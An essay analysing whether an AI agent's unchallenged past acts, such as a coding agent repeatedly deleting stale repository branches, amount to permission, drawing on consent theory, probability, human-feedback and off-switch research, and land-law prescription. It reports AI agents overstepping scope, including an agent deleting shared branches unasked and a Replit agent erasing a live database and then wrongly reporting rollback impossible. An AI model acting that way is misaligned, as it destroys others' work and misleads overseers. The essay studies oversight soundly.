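# When unchallenged past actions should count as permission for an AI agent

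## What does it mean for an unchallenged act to count as permission?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by running commands or sending messages. Agents sometimes do things nobody told them to do. Often nobody objects, and when the same chance comes up again, the question is whether the earlier silence permits the agent to act again. Courts have faced the same question about neighbours who cross a field, clerks who sign for an employer and customers who always pay late, and they have not always given the same answer.

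### Agents, principals and tool calls

Definitions of "AI agent" differ mainly in how much human oversight they assume. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision" to pursue complex goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes even less, "little to no human oversight", and its examples of what an agent does include creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents. The amount of oversight matters greatly when deciding whether silence counts as permission, because people can't object to acts they don't know about.

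A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, called a tool call, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. To delete a file, for instance, the model emits a tool call that names the delete operation and the file. Because the model never runs anything itself, a person or another program can still refuse the request before the operation runs.

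An agent's principal is the person or body that it acts for and that may instruct it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, separates principals from people whose interests the model should weigh but for whom it does not act, such as third parties in a conversation. This distinction can be hard to draw in a workplace. A developer who shares the codebase but never instructs the agent is probably not its principal, yet may have a lot to lose. Even the basic mechanisms are unsettled. In early 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how systems should handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone else.

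An authorization, or permission, is a principal's decision that the agent may do a given act. Its scope is the acts, targets, circumstances and period it covers, and people rarely spell that out. In tests of three coding agents, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) counted 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. When the experimenters wrote the rules out and reran the complete tasks, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. So a lot of overstepping seems to come from boundaries nobody wrote down. The benchmark tasks did have boundaries, though, even where the agents couldn't read them. A real team may have no view about an act until it causes trouble, so the team's silence before then is hard to read as a decision.

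### One approval and a standing approval

A permission prompt appears before an agent acts and lets the user approve or refuse one action. In a typical prompt, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the command "npm test", explains that it runs the test suite, and asks whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, "Yes" covers only that run. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule, and later sessions in the same repository run matching commands without asking. The saved rule is a standing permission, which is an express authorization for a class of future acts.

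A standing permission differs from silence because someone chose to grant it, and its text is on file, where the user can read or delete it. Claude Code offers a standing permission only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. Forty unchallenged acts leave no such text, so anyone who wants to treat them as a standing permission also has to work out what it permits.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, defines approval more narrowly: it covers one exact effect on one exact state, never a goal. In the sample code, an approval expires after fifteen minutes and works only once. If anything the human reviewed has changed in the meantime, the program must stop and prepare a new request. A standing rule for "npm test" would fail that standard because the code under test changes all the time, though few people mind such a rule for tests. The slides allow for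 this by grading effects. An agent may read logs or edit its own working copy automatically, but sending email or publishing grades requires exact human approval, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

Explicit approval can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that after enough of them people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A click therefore isn't always a considered decision, but it is at least something the right person did at the right moment, which may not be true of silence.

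### Forty releases

Suppose a software team keeps its code in a shared repository. Developers work on branches, which are separate lines of work that they later merge into the main line. A merged branch is mostly clutter. A branch is stale if nobody has touched it for a long time, whether or not its author merged it.

A team has a coding agent that prepares releases. After the first release, the agent also deletes the stale branches, though nobody has told it whether to do so. It does the same after each of the next thirty-nine releases, and nobody comments. At the forty-first release, one of the stale branches holds a colleague's unmerged work. If the agent deletes that branch, the shared copy will be lost, and the colleague may not have another.

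The agent runs unattended, so no permission prompt ever appears. Such systems have no one to ask, according to UT Austin's slides, and approval exists only where somebody builds it in. Each deletion goes through because the agent's account on the code repository can delete branches. That access doesn't show that a principal ever decided anything about branches.

Real agents have come close to this. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Anthropic calls this "overeager", meaning that the action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's permission checker for Claude Code treats whatever the agent chooses on its own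 as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

Under that rule, the first deletion was out of bounds. The forty-first is less clear, because someone could argue that a long enough silence is a way of saying otherwise. Anthropic also cautions, about cases where a user had earlier approved a similar action, that "one approval isn't a pattern". That seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether forty silences are a pattern.

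### Consent, reliance and repose

Unchallenged conduct can matter in three separate ways, each of which needs its own safeguards. It can be evidence that the principal consents, it can create reliance that deserves protection, and the time that passes without a challenge can end a dispute.

Silence can be evidence of consent. If the team's lead reads the release log every time, sees the list of deleted branches, and could stop the practice with one message, the lead's silence suggests that they are content with it. If nobody opens the log, the same forty silences suggest almost nothing, because no one knew there was anything to object to. The inference depends on knowledge and a real chance to say no, so those are the safeguards to ask for. UT Austin's slides similarly warn programmers never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. If the lead later writes that the branches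 should stay, the earlier silence no longer supports an inference of consent, however long it lasted.

When someone has relied on an unchallenged practice, their position matters much more than what the silent party actually thought. Say a developer scrapped a clean-up script around the tenth release because the agent was doing the job and the lead seemed happy with it. Ending the practice overnight would now cause that developer real inconvenience, even if the lead had privately disliked the deletions all along. Estoppel, a rule that stops someone from asserting a right after leading another person to rely on its not being asserted, has the same basis. The strength of the developer's claim depends on whether the reliance was real and reasonable, and whether the lead's silence brought it about. The developer may need only fair warning before the practice changes.

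An AI agent doesn't fit easily into this. It has spent no money and turned down no other work in reliance on the team's silence, and it is hard to see what it would lose by stopping. But the people around it can lose something, including the colleague, who left unmerged work in the shared store assuming it would stay there.

The law also ends old disputes because enough time has passed, a principle called repose. It has little to do with consent, as a pollution case shows. CTS Corporation ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, where it stored trichloroethylene and another industrial chemical. It sold the site in 1987, promising that the land was environmentally sound. Later owners and their neighbours sued in 2011, saying they had learned only in 2009, from the Environmental Protection Agency, that contaminants had reached their well water.

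North Carolina had a statute of repose that barred suits brought more than ten years after the defendant's last culpable act. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law meant to help people who discover harm late did not override that statute. The federal law applied only to statutes of limitations, which start to run when a claim arises and which courts can pause when extraordinary circumstances delay a diligent plaintiff. Courts can't pause a statute of repose for that reason, and it can expire before the injury happens.

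Nobody would read the neighbours' silence as agreement to chemicals in their wells. The statute stood in their way because a legislature had decided that defendants should at some point be free of old claims. The safeguards are a long period that a public body fixes in advance and a definite starting date. What the defendant gains is narrow, too: freedom from suit over old conduct. A company that dumped more chemicals tomorrow would start a new clock. (Prescription, by which long, open use of another's land without permission becomes a right to go on using it, does reach forward, and it has demanding conditions of its own.)

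Much of the trouble comes from mixing these up. Someone points to how long a practice has lasted, which is a reason for repose, and concludes that the team must have agreed to it, without asking whether anyone knew. Or someone shows that the lead tolerated the deletions and then treats that tolerance as an entitlement the lead can't withdraw, though nobody had relied on it. For the branches, repose could at most mean that the team should stop arguing over a deletion from the third release. It doesn't permit a deletion from the forty-first, which hasn't happened yet.

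### Nobody objected, nothing went wrong

The Asheville case also illustrates the difference between nobody objecting to an act and nothing going wrong because of it, which people tend to confuse. These landowners brought no suit for more than twenty years after the sale, even though, on their account, the contamination dated from the years when the plant was running. People may also object when nothing has gone wrong, and a team lead may well complain about a deletion that did no harm.

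After forty releases without a comment, the team still doesn't know whether anything was lost. Whoever wrote a deleted branch may have left the company, or may not have looked for it yet. The team can't rely on the agent's own account either. UT Austin's slides describe an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database during a code freeze in July 2025, then reported that rollback was impossible, although it later worked. The slides advise checking the actual effects, because an agent's report is not evidence. For the branches, someone would have to compare what the agent deleted with what is in the main line.

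The two claims also support different conclusions. A lack of objections from people who knew about the act and could speak up is evidence about whether the principal wants it, while a lack of harm is evidence about whether it is safe. A safe act can still lack permission. For example, a house guest might rearrange the host's bookshelves forty times without damaging a book, even though the host never agreed to it.

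Suppose somebody checks and finds that every branch the agent has deleted so far held only merged work. Then the forty deletions were harmless for a reason that doesn't apply to the colleague's branch, which holds unmerged work. Whether the forty-first deletion continues the same practice depends on how the practice is described. It does if the practice is "deleting stale branches", but not if it is "deleting stale branches whose work is already in the main line". Under the second description, the team has never seen the agent do this before.

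## How much do silence and earlier success show?

By the forty-first release, the team with the branch-deleting agent has gone forty releases without an objection or any visible damage. Both the silence and the lack of visible damage are much weaker evidence than they seem.

### When silence is consent

John Locke held that only a person's own consent can put them under a government, yet hardly anybody has ever given that consent in words. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he therefore argued that people can consent tacitly, without saying anything. Anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby agrees to obey its laws, whether they own land there, take a room for a week or are "barely travelling freely on the highway". But the obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment does, so a traveller who leaves the country owes it nothing more. And a foreigner who lives there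 quietly for a lifetime still doesn't become a member of the society, because Locke required an express promise for that.

David Hume thought even this was too much. In *Of the Original Contract*, he wrote that staying can imply consent only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real option of leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man had no chance to object beforehand, and once awake he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning, so his staying doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

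The philosopher A. John Simmons turned complaints of this kind into a test. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts from a case where silence plainly is consent. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, says that attendance is mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The directors have now agreed to come on Tuesday, just as if they had all shouted "aye". For silence to work like this, Simmons requires five things:

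1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows it. This includes being awake and aware of what is happening.
2. There is a definite period, of reasonable length, when someone invites objections or objections are clearly appropriate, and the person knows how to make one.
3. The person can tell when it becomes too late to object, because this is obvious or someone has made it clear.
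4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable, and reasonably easy to carry out.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out silences that come from misunderstanding. The last two rule out silences from people who understand but would find it too difficult or too harmful to object. Condition 4 would fail if board tradition accepted objections only in the form of a perfect back handspring, and condition 5 would fail if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected. Minor deterrents don't prevent consent, so a director who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous, or might not give him a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons adds that consent of any kind must be intentional, knowing and voluntary. He waives the five conditions if the person confirms that their silence meant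 yes.

Suppose the lead in the branch example reads every release log. The lead could object with one message and suffer no consequences, so conditions 4 and 5 hold. The other three fail because nobody asked the lead a question, the lead had no reason to think silence would settle anything, and nobody ever opened or closed a period for objections. By Simmons's test, the lead hasn't consented in any of the forty releases.

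A lead who reads the log every time and never complains is probably fine with the deletions, but that doesn't mean the lead consented to them. Simmons separates approval, which is an attitude, from consent, which is an act. Someone can approve of an action without authorizing it, or authorize one they dislike. He also distinguishes a sign of consent from conduct that merely "implies consent", for instance by suggesting that the person would have agreed if asked. The lead's silence at best implies consent in this sense.

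Some later writers accept tacit consent more readily. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer might and treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops the idea that residence amounts to consent and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. If Davis is right, the lead's silence could count as consent until someone gave a reason to doubt it, and the argument would depend on how strong the presumption is. But both are writing about political authority, and a state can't easily ask each of its citizens. A coding agent can ask its team lead in one line, so presuming the answer is harder to justify.

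### Forty silences as evidence

Even when the lead's silence isn't consent, it can be evidence of what the lead wants, and a simple model shows how strong that evidence is. Let q be the chance that the lead notices the deletions in a given release, and let r be the chance that a lead who notices them and disapproves says so. Assume for now that a lead who approves always stays silent. A lead who disapproves objects with probability qr, and so stays silent with probability 1 − qr.

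For example, q = 0.2 and r = 0.9 are invented numbers, but they could fit a busy lead who complains about most things they dislike. Then qr is 0.18, so a disapproving lead stays silent after any one release with probability 0.82. Silence is therefore very weak evidence of approval, since it is only 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times as likely from a lead who approves as from one who doesn't.

Forty silences would be much stronger evidence of approval if noticing were independent each time, with the lead deciding at random after every release whether to open the log. The chance that a disapproving lead stays silent throughout would then be 0.82 to the power of 40, or about 0.00036. Someone who began with even odds should then put the odds of approval at roughly 2,800 to 1 (1 divided by 0.00036), which is a probability of about 99.96%.

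In practice, some leads read every log, while others set up a mail filter in the first week and never see one again. So let q = 0.2 mean that there is a 20% chance that this lead reads every log and an 80% chance that they read none. A disapproving lead who reads none will stay silent through all forty releases. One who reads them all has a 10% chance of staying silent each time, so their chance of staying silent all forty times is effectively zero. The total probability of forty silences from a disapproving lead is therefore about 0.8. If an approving lead would always stay silent, the silences favour approval by 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1. That raises the probability of approval from 50% to about 56%.

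| What the team knows | Odds favouring approval | Even prior odds become |
|---|---|---|
| One silence | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| Forty silences, noticing independent each time | about 2,800 to 1 | 99.96% |
| Forty silences, lead reads all the logs or none | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Forty silences, lead reads every log, but one disapprover in ten never complains | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If the lead reads either all the logs or none, the thirty-nine silences after the first add almost no evidence. More generally, the odds can never exceed 1 divided by the chance that a disapproving lead would never speak up. If there is a 5% chance that nobody opens the log, the odds cannot exceed 20 to 1, whether the agent has made forty releases or four thousand. A lead who reads the logs but habitually doesn't complain limits the odds in the same way, as the last row of the table shows.

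A real lead is presumably somewhere between the die-roller and the one with the mail filter. The length of the record can't show where, because a lead who approves and a lead who never looks leave the same record. A sign that the lead read one particular log would help much more. Suppose the lead once wrote back to correct a typo in the twelfth log, two lines below the list of deleted branches. For that release q is close to 1, so the lead's silence about the branches favours approval by about 10 to 1. That one silence is stronger evidence than forty silences about logs that may have gone unread, which is also a good reason for the law of agency to give so much weight to what the principal knew.

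Prior odds of 1 to 1 may also be too high. If only one lead in ten would want an agent to delete branches unasked, the likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises the probability of approval from 10% to about 12%.

### Do people who approve stay silent?

Some people speak up when they approve and stay silent when they disapprove, which is the opposite of the model's assumption. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people train a software agent or a robot by reacting to what it does. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked online participants to teach a virtual agent simple behaviours by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. They sorted 227 training sessions by what the trainer usually did. The trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 sessions, and mostly punished wrong actions and ignored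 correct ones in only 6. The trainer usually responded to both kinds of action in another 93 sessions and rarely responded at all in the remaining 3.

If a trainer rewards 90% of correct actions and ignores 90% of wrong ones, silence is nine times as likely after a mistake as after a success. Forty silences from that trainer would be strong evidence that the agent was making mistakes. I would not apply the results of the 125 sessions directly to an office, where few people thank anyone for tidying branches. But if a lead usually thanks the agent for such work and this time replies without mentioning the branches, that silence may well count against the agent.

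The participants knew they were there to give feedback, while a team lead has other work to do.

Telling people that silence means yes doesn't necessarily make their silence a reliable sign of approval. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 26 volunteers watched a Pac-Man player and marked its moves as correct or bad. On average, they were silent 30% of the time. The experimenters later told half of them that the player would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. On one of the two boards, a learning program averaged 371 points with feedback from the "silence is good" group and 410 with feedback from the "silence is bad" group. It averaged 413 with the feedback the same people had given before being told anything about silence, and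 354 with no teacher at all. This is a small result, since each group had only thirteen people.

The learning program also assumed that each judgment was right 70% of the time, independently of the others, so ten approvals of the same move would favour the move by about 4,800 to 1. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. A lead who misreads the line about branches may also be more likely to misread it again.

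Silence may also become weaker evidence over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired. It also found that people judged the same action differently depending on how the learner had behaved before. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some researchers design for trainers who may not be paying attention.

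Robotics has a close parallel to the branch case, because a supervisor can take over the controls at any moment and usually doesn't. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, that train a robot directly on whatever actions the supervisor left alone. Its own method models when people choose to step in, and learns from that. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. If an agent deletes the wrong branch and the release still goes out on time, a supervisor who watches for delays sees nothing to correct.

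### How little one click shows

Express approval should be better evidence than silence, since someone has at least answered a question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved.

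Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had a stake in this comparison because it ran the study while deciding to make the checker the default, but the human rate would still be low after correcting for a fairly large bias.

Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. If we treat that as the approval rate for ordinary commands, we can roughly estimate how much one approval shows. Testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so approval is about 1.12 times as likely for an ordinary command as for a dangerous one (0.97/0.864). Someone who thought a command equally likely to be either should move from 50% to about 53% confidence that it is ordinary after seeing it approved. Late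 in a session, when testers approved 95% of dangerous commands, the ratio is about 1.02 and confidence rises only to 50.5%. A refusal is more informative, because it is about four and a half times as likely for a dangerous command as for an ordinary one (13.6% against 3%).

This calculation combines figures from testers and real users, so it could be off in either direction. Developers working on a live product might check more carefully than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk, or less carefully, because nobody is evaluating them. The 97% is also the approval rate for every prompt real users see, including any dangerous ones, rather than for commands known to be safe. Correcting for this would make little difference, since the ratio would rise only to 1.16 even if users approved every ordinary command. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue alone, because testers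 who reach a fiftieth prompt may differ from those who don't. And since each tester saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether the same people would miss a second one. If they would, a long run of approvals has the same weakness as a long run of silences.

Users are more careless about some approvals than others. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People who reject that many plans are evidently reading them, though we can't calculate a ratio because the article doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad.

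A click is an act in Simmons's sense, so it can authorize the command even if it is poor evidence of approval. But a reflexive click may not meet the requirement that consent be knowing. If the lead reads the logs, their silence might be quite good evidence of approval without authorizing anything.

### Waiting for the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes when an agent can learn from not being stopped. In it, a robot wants whatever is good for a human but isn't sure whether a planned act is good. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait to be switched off or allowed to go ahead. A rational human stops bad acts and allows good ones, so if the human leaves the switch alone, the robot learns that the act is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting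 at once, and is strictly better whenever the act could be good or bad.

Suppose that deleting a branch has a value of 1 if the branch is clutter and −10 if it isn't, and that the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Deleting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Waiting for a rational human to decide is worth 0.95 on average, because the human blocks the bad deletions.

The benefit of asking depends on how well the human's choice tracks the value of the act. The paper's counterexample is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Anthropic's testers were more reliable than a toddler would be, but not by much. If the human allows 97% of good deletions and 86.4% of bad ones, asking is worth about 0.49, a little more than not asking. With the late-session figure of 95% for bad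 ones, it is worth slightly less than 0.45, so with these invented stakes the agent would gain nothing by asking. This doesn't give the agent the right to stop asking, because the game covers only the information in the answer and leaves out who is entitled to decide.

The original game also assumed that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the best joint strategy can have the robot act without waiting for the human, even when the human is perfectly rational. Their example involves deleting files. The human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Running code written for the old system is worth 3 on that system and -1 on the new one. Running code written for the new system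 is worth 5 on that system but -5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human's go-ahead reflects only what the human can see, which here doesn't include which code is about to run. Similarly, a team lead who sees only a list of branch names can't tell which branches hold unmerged work. Garber and colleagues also proved that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. In the branch example, the assistant would put "contains unmerged work" next to the relevant names.

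Both games have only one round, so neither covers repeated silence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a human who makes mistakes, but it also leaves repeated interaction for later work.

Other research infers people's preferences from the state they leave the world in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a room where a person has been walking around for some time without breaking a vase in the middle. Careless walking would probably have broken it, so a robot can infer that the person wants it intact. The paper's algorithm considers what the person might have done before the robot arrived and finds the preferences that best explain the room's current state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, where an untrodden carpet suggests that people have been avoiding it on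 purpose.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of what they wanted, so the robot gave it almost no weight and walked through it. When Shah and colleagues made the robot unsure where the person had started, it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided breaking it.

Nobody has restored a deleted branch, but that doesn't show that the team likes the repository tidy. We can infer what people want from the state of their surroundings only if they shaped those surroundings, and the agent has been shaping the repository for forty releases. Also, only someone who missed a branch would restore it. The old branches that existed before the first release are better evidence of what the team did when left to itself, though people may have wanted them or may just not have got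 round to deleting them.

### Forty acts without harm

Suppose that each deletion has the same unknown chance p of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance of forty harmless deletions in a row is then (1 − p)⁴⁰. If p were above about 7.2%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so 7.2% is the usual 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per deletion.

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. But the record is also consistent with a rate of 7.2%, which would give the team about a 53% chance of at least one harmful deletion in the next ten. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 harmless deletions in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000. Reversible actions don't need that much evidence, but forty deletions is a short record for an action that can destroy a colleague's only copy.

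The bound also counts only harm that somebody would have noticed. If the team discovers half of its losses, forty deletions without a known loss allow a loss rate of up to 14.4%. The bound also holds only if the next act resembles the earlier ones. If all forty deleted branches held only merged work, the record sets no limit on the risk to the colleague's unmerged branch. A much longer record of the same kind wouldn't set one either, and it wouldn't give the agent any authority.

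Repeated success can also change what people are willing to call a problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, which wasn't supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found gas damage to an O-ring. They analysed it and decided that there was enough safety margin, and the flights continued. Engineers found more damage after later flights, and each safe return helped to make it look acceptable. On 28 January 1986, in colder weather than at any earlier launch, a joint leaked and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

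Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the organization's own procedures, but the standard they applied moved a little each time they accepted something it had once ruled out. She didn't think managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. All twenty-four shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. By the same arithmetic as for the branches, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. Even that figure applied only if the next launch resembled the earlier ones, and the cold made it different.

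The flights with damaged O-rings were recorded as successes, and a software team could record its own problems the same way. For example, a developer might have noticed after the twenty-third release that a branch was missing and restored it from a copy on an old laptop. Because no work was lost, nobody would have called it harm, and by the thirtieth release everyone would have known to keep a local copy. If the team counts that episode as a failure, it has one failure in forty instead of none, and the upper bound rises from 7.2% to about 11.3%.

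## How does long, unopposed use of land become a right?

In land law, an owner who doesn't object for long enough can permanently lose a right, whether or not the silence meant consent. Prescription can give a neighbour or a whole village a permanent right to use someone else's land, for instance to cross it or play games on it. Adverse possession can give ownership to a person who occupies land as if it were their own, without the owner's consent. Permission defeats both kinds of claim, so these rules don't support the argument that an AI agent's unchallenged habit has become an entitlement through implied permission.

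### The missing grant

A glebe is land that provides income for a parish priest. The glebe at Sunningwell in Oxfordshire is a field of about ten acres. The rector let it for grazing, and villagers walked their dogs, flew kites, picked blackberries and tobogganed there. In 1978 the field passed to a church finance board, which got planning permission in 1994 to build two houses on it. The parish council then applied to register the field as a village green, which would stop the building. A 1965 statute allowed registration if local people had used the land "as of right" for sports and pastimes for at least twenty years. The House of Lords ruled for the villagers in *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (1999).

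Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, traced the words "as of right" back through centuries of legal fiction. In Roman law, a person could become the owner of land by possessing it in good faith for a set period, originally two years. English judges instead asked whether long use showed that some past owner had granted a right. In theory the use had to go back to 1189, when Richard I became king. Nobody could prove that, so judges let juries presume it from use within living memory, and later from twenty years' use. If the use clearly couldn't be that old, the jury could presume that a more recent owner had granted the right in a document since lost. Chief Justice Cockburn complained in 1867 that juries had to find such a grant even though nobody in court had "the shadow of a belief" in it.

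The fiction of a permanent grant helps to explain why permission matters so much. A neighbour has openly driven a cart across a yard for twenty years, and the owner could have stopped it but never did. The owner's inaction would make sense if the owner had once granted a permanent right of way. It would also make sense if the owner had said "go ahead for now", and then there is no reason to presume a permanent grant.

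### What each condition protects

English lawyers still state the main conditions in Latin as *nec vi, nec clam, nec precario*, meaning without force, without secrecy and without permission. According to Lord Hoffmann, all three conditions exist because nobody could reasonably expect an owner to resist use that is forced, secret or permitted. Owners shouldn't lose rights to people who use force, they can't resist use they don't know about, and they have no reason to resist use they have agreed to for a limited time.

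The other conditions are the owner's acquiescence and the length of the use. In an 1881 opinion that courts still quote, Mr Justice Fry wrote that an owner acquiesces only if they know of the acts, have the power to stop them, and don't use it. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Barkas) v North Yorkshire County Council* (2014) repeats his account and adds that time when the owner is unable to object doesn't count towards the required period.

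| Condition | Whom it protects | What stops the clock |
|---|---|---|
| No force | An owner who resists or protests | A clear objection that users can see |
| No secrecy | An owner who couldn't have known | Hiding the use |
| No permission | An owner who lends the use of the land | Permission, even if it is free and open-ended |
| Continuous use for the full period | An owner who ignores a few stray visits | A real break in the use |
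| A power to object | An owner who can't legally stop the use | Any time when the owner lacks that power |

If something interrupts the required period, the user normally has to start again. The user also gains no partial right before the period ends. A person who has crossed a field for nineteen years is still trespassing, and the owner can sue over recent crossings or put up a fence. The UK Supreme Court said explicitly in *Barkas* that a "tolerated trespasser" is still a trespasser. If the branch-deleting agent were in the position of someone acquiring a right of way, its fortieth deletion would be as unauthorized as its first.

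Once the period is complete, it is too late to object. In one case, a cottage owner had used a track across a neighbouring estate since 1975 to reach a forest. The estate's owners knew about it and said nothing until they wrote to him in October 1998. His use stopped being "as of right" when they wrote, but by then he had more than the twenty years he needed.

Long use can become a right even if the users never believed they had one. At Sunningwell, the inspector who held the public inquiry had advised the county council to refuse the application because villagers hadn't thought of the right as belonging only to the village. The House of Lords held that the test was how their use would have looked to the owner, not what they believed. It therefore didn't matter if some of them had never thought about the right or had known they had no right to be there.

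An American court reached a similar result for a family who mistakenly thought they were using a public road. The Stinsons lived on remote land in Williamson County, Tennessee, from 1945 to about 1967, and reached it by a dirt lane across a neighbour's property. The neighbouring owners knew the family used the lane and never tried to control it, and the family never asked for permission. Brenda Sue Bobo and her husband bought the neighbouring land in the 1970s, and in 1999 she had some of the Stinsons arrested for trespassing. The family sued, and won in the Tennessee Court of Appeals in *Boyd Stinson, et al v. Brenda Sue Bobo* (2003). Tennessee requires twenty years of open and continuous use, which the family had completed by 1967. Bobo argued that the earlier owners couldn't have acquiesced in a private right because nobody had told them the family was claiming one. The court answered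 that "it is the use itself that creates the duty to object".

Bobo also said she had let the Stinsons cross when the ground was dry. Such permission from an owner in 1950 might have defeated their claim, but they already had the right by the time Bobo owned the land.

### Toleration isn't permission

The phrase "as of right" is confusing because it means almost the opposite of "by right". People who use land by right have permission or some other legal entitlement, while people who use it as of right have neither but behave as if they did. In *Barkas*, residents of Whitby in Yorkshire had used a playing field for at least fifty years and wanted to register it as a village green. They lost because the council had provided the field for public recreation under housing legislation. They had always been entitled to be there, so none of their use counted towards the twenty years required for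 registration.

Payment can have the same effect. In a 1903 case, a woman and the previous owners of her premises had taken carts and horses through the yard of a neighbouring inn for well over forty years, paying the innkeeper fifteen shillings a year. The judges took the payments as a sign that each year's use had the innkeeper's permission. They therefore denied her a permanent right of way, which she would probably have won if no one had paid.

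Courts therefore have to distinguish an owner who permits something from one who merely puts up with it. At Sunningwell, the church board argued that a series of kindly rectors had tolerated the villagers, and that owners shouldn't lose out for being good-natured. It relied on a judge's warning from 1891 against a rule that would "force people to be churlish about their rights". Lord Hoffmann agreed that this was a concern, but thought that if courts took it too far, nobody could ever acquire a right by prescription, because every successful claim involves an owner who put up with something. So the rectors' toleration didn't defeat the villagers' claim.

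Permission requires some positive act by the owner. In *Regina v. City of Sunderland ex parte Beresford* (2003), the House of Lords considered a large area of grass in Washington, near Sunderland. Its public owners had mowed it for years and put up wooden benches in 1977 for a royal visit. The city council claimed that the mowing and the benches amounted to permission. The judges disagreed, because an owner might mow the grass just to keep the place tidy, and encouraging people to use land doesn't tell them that the owner can send them away.

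The judges accepted that an owner can give permission without words. Lord Bingham's example was an owner who occasionally closes the land for a day, which shows that people come on other days only because the owner lets them. Lord Walker's examples were charging an entrance fee, and giving a nod or a wave in a small village where everyone knows what it means.

The UK Supreme Court decided in *Barkas* that nobody should rely on *Beresford* any longer, because the authorities in Washington had set the land aside for public recreation and so people had been using it by right. But the *Barkas* judges approved what most of the *Beresford* judges had said about the difference between silence and permission, and that part is still good law.

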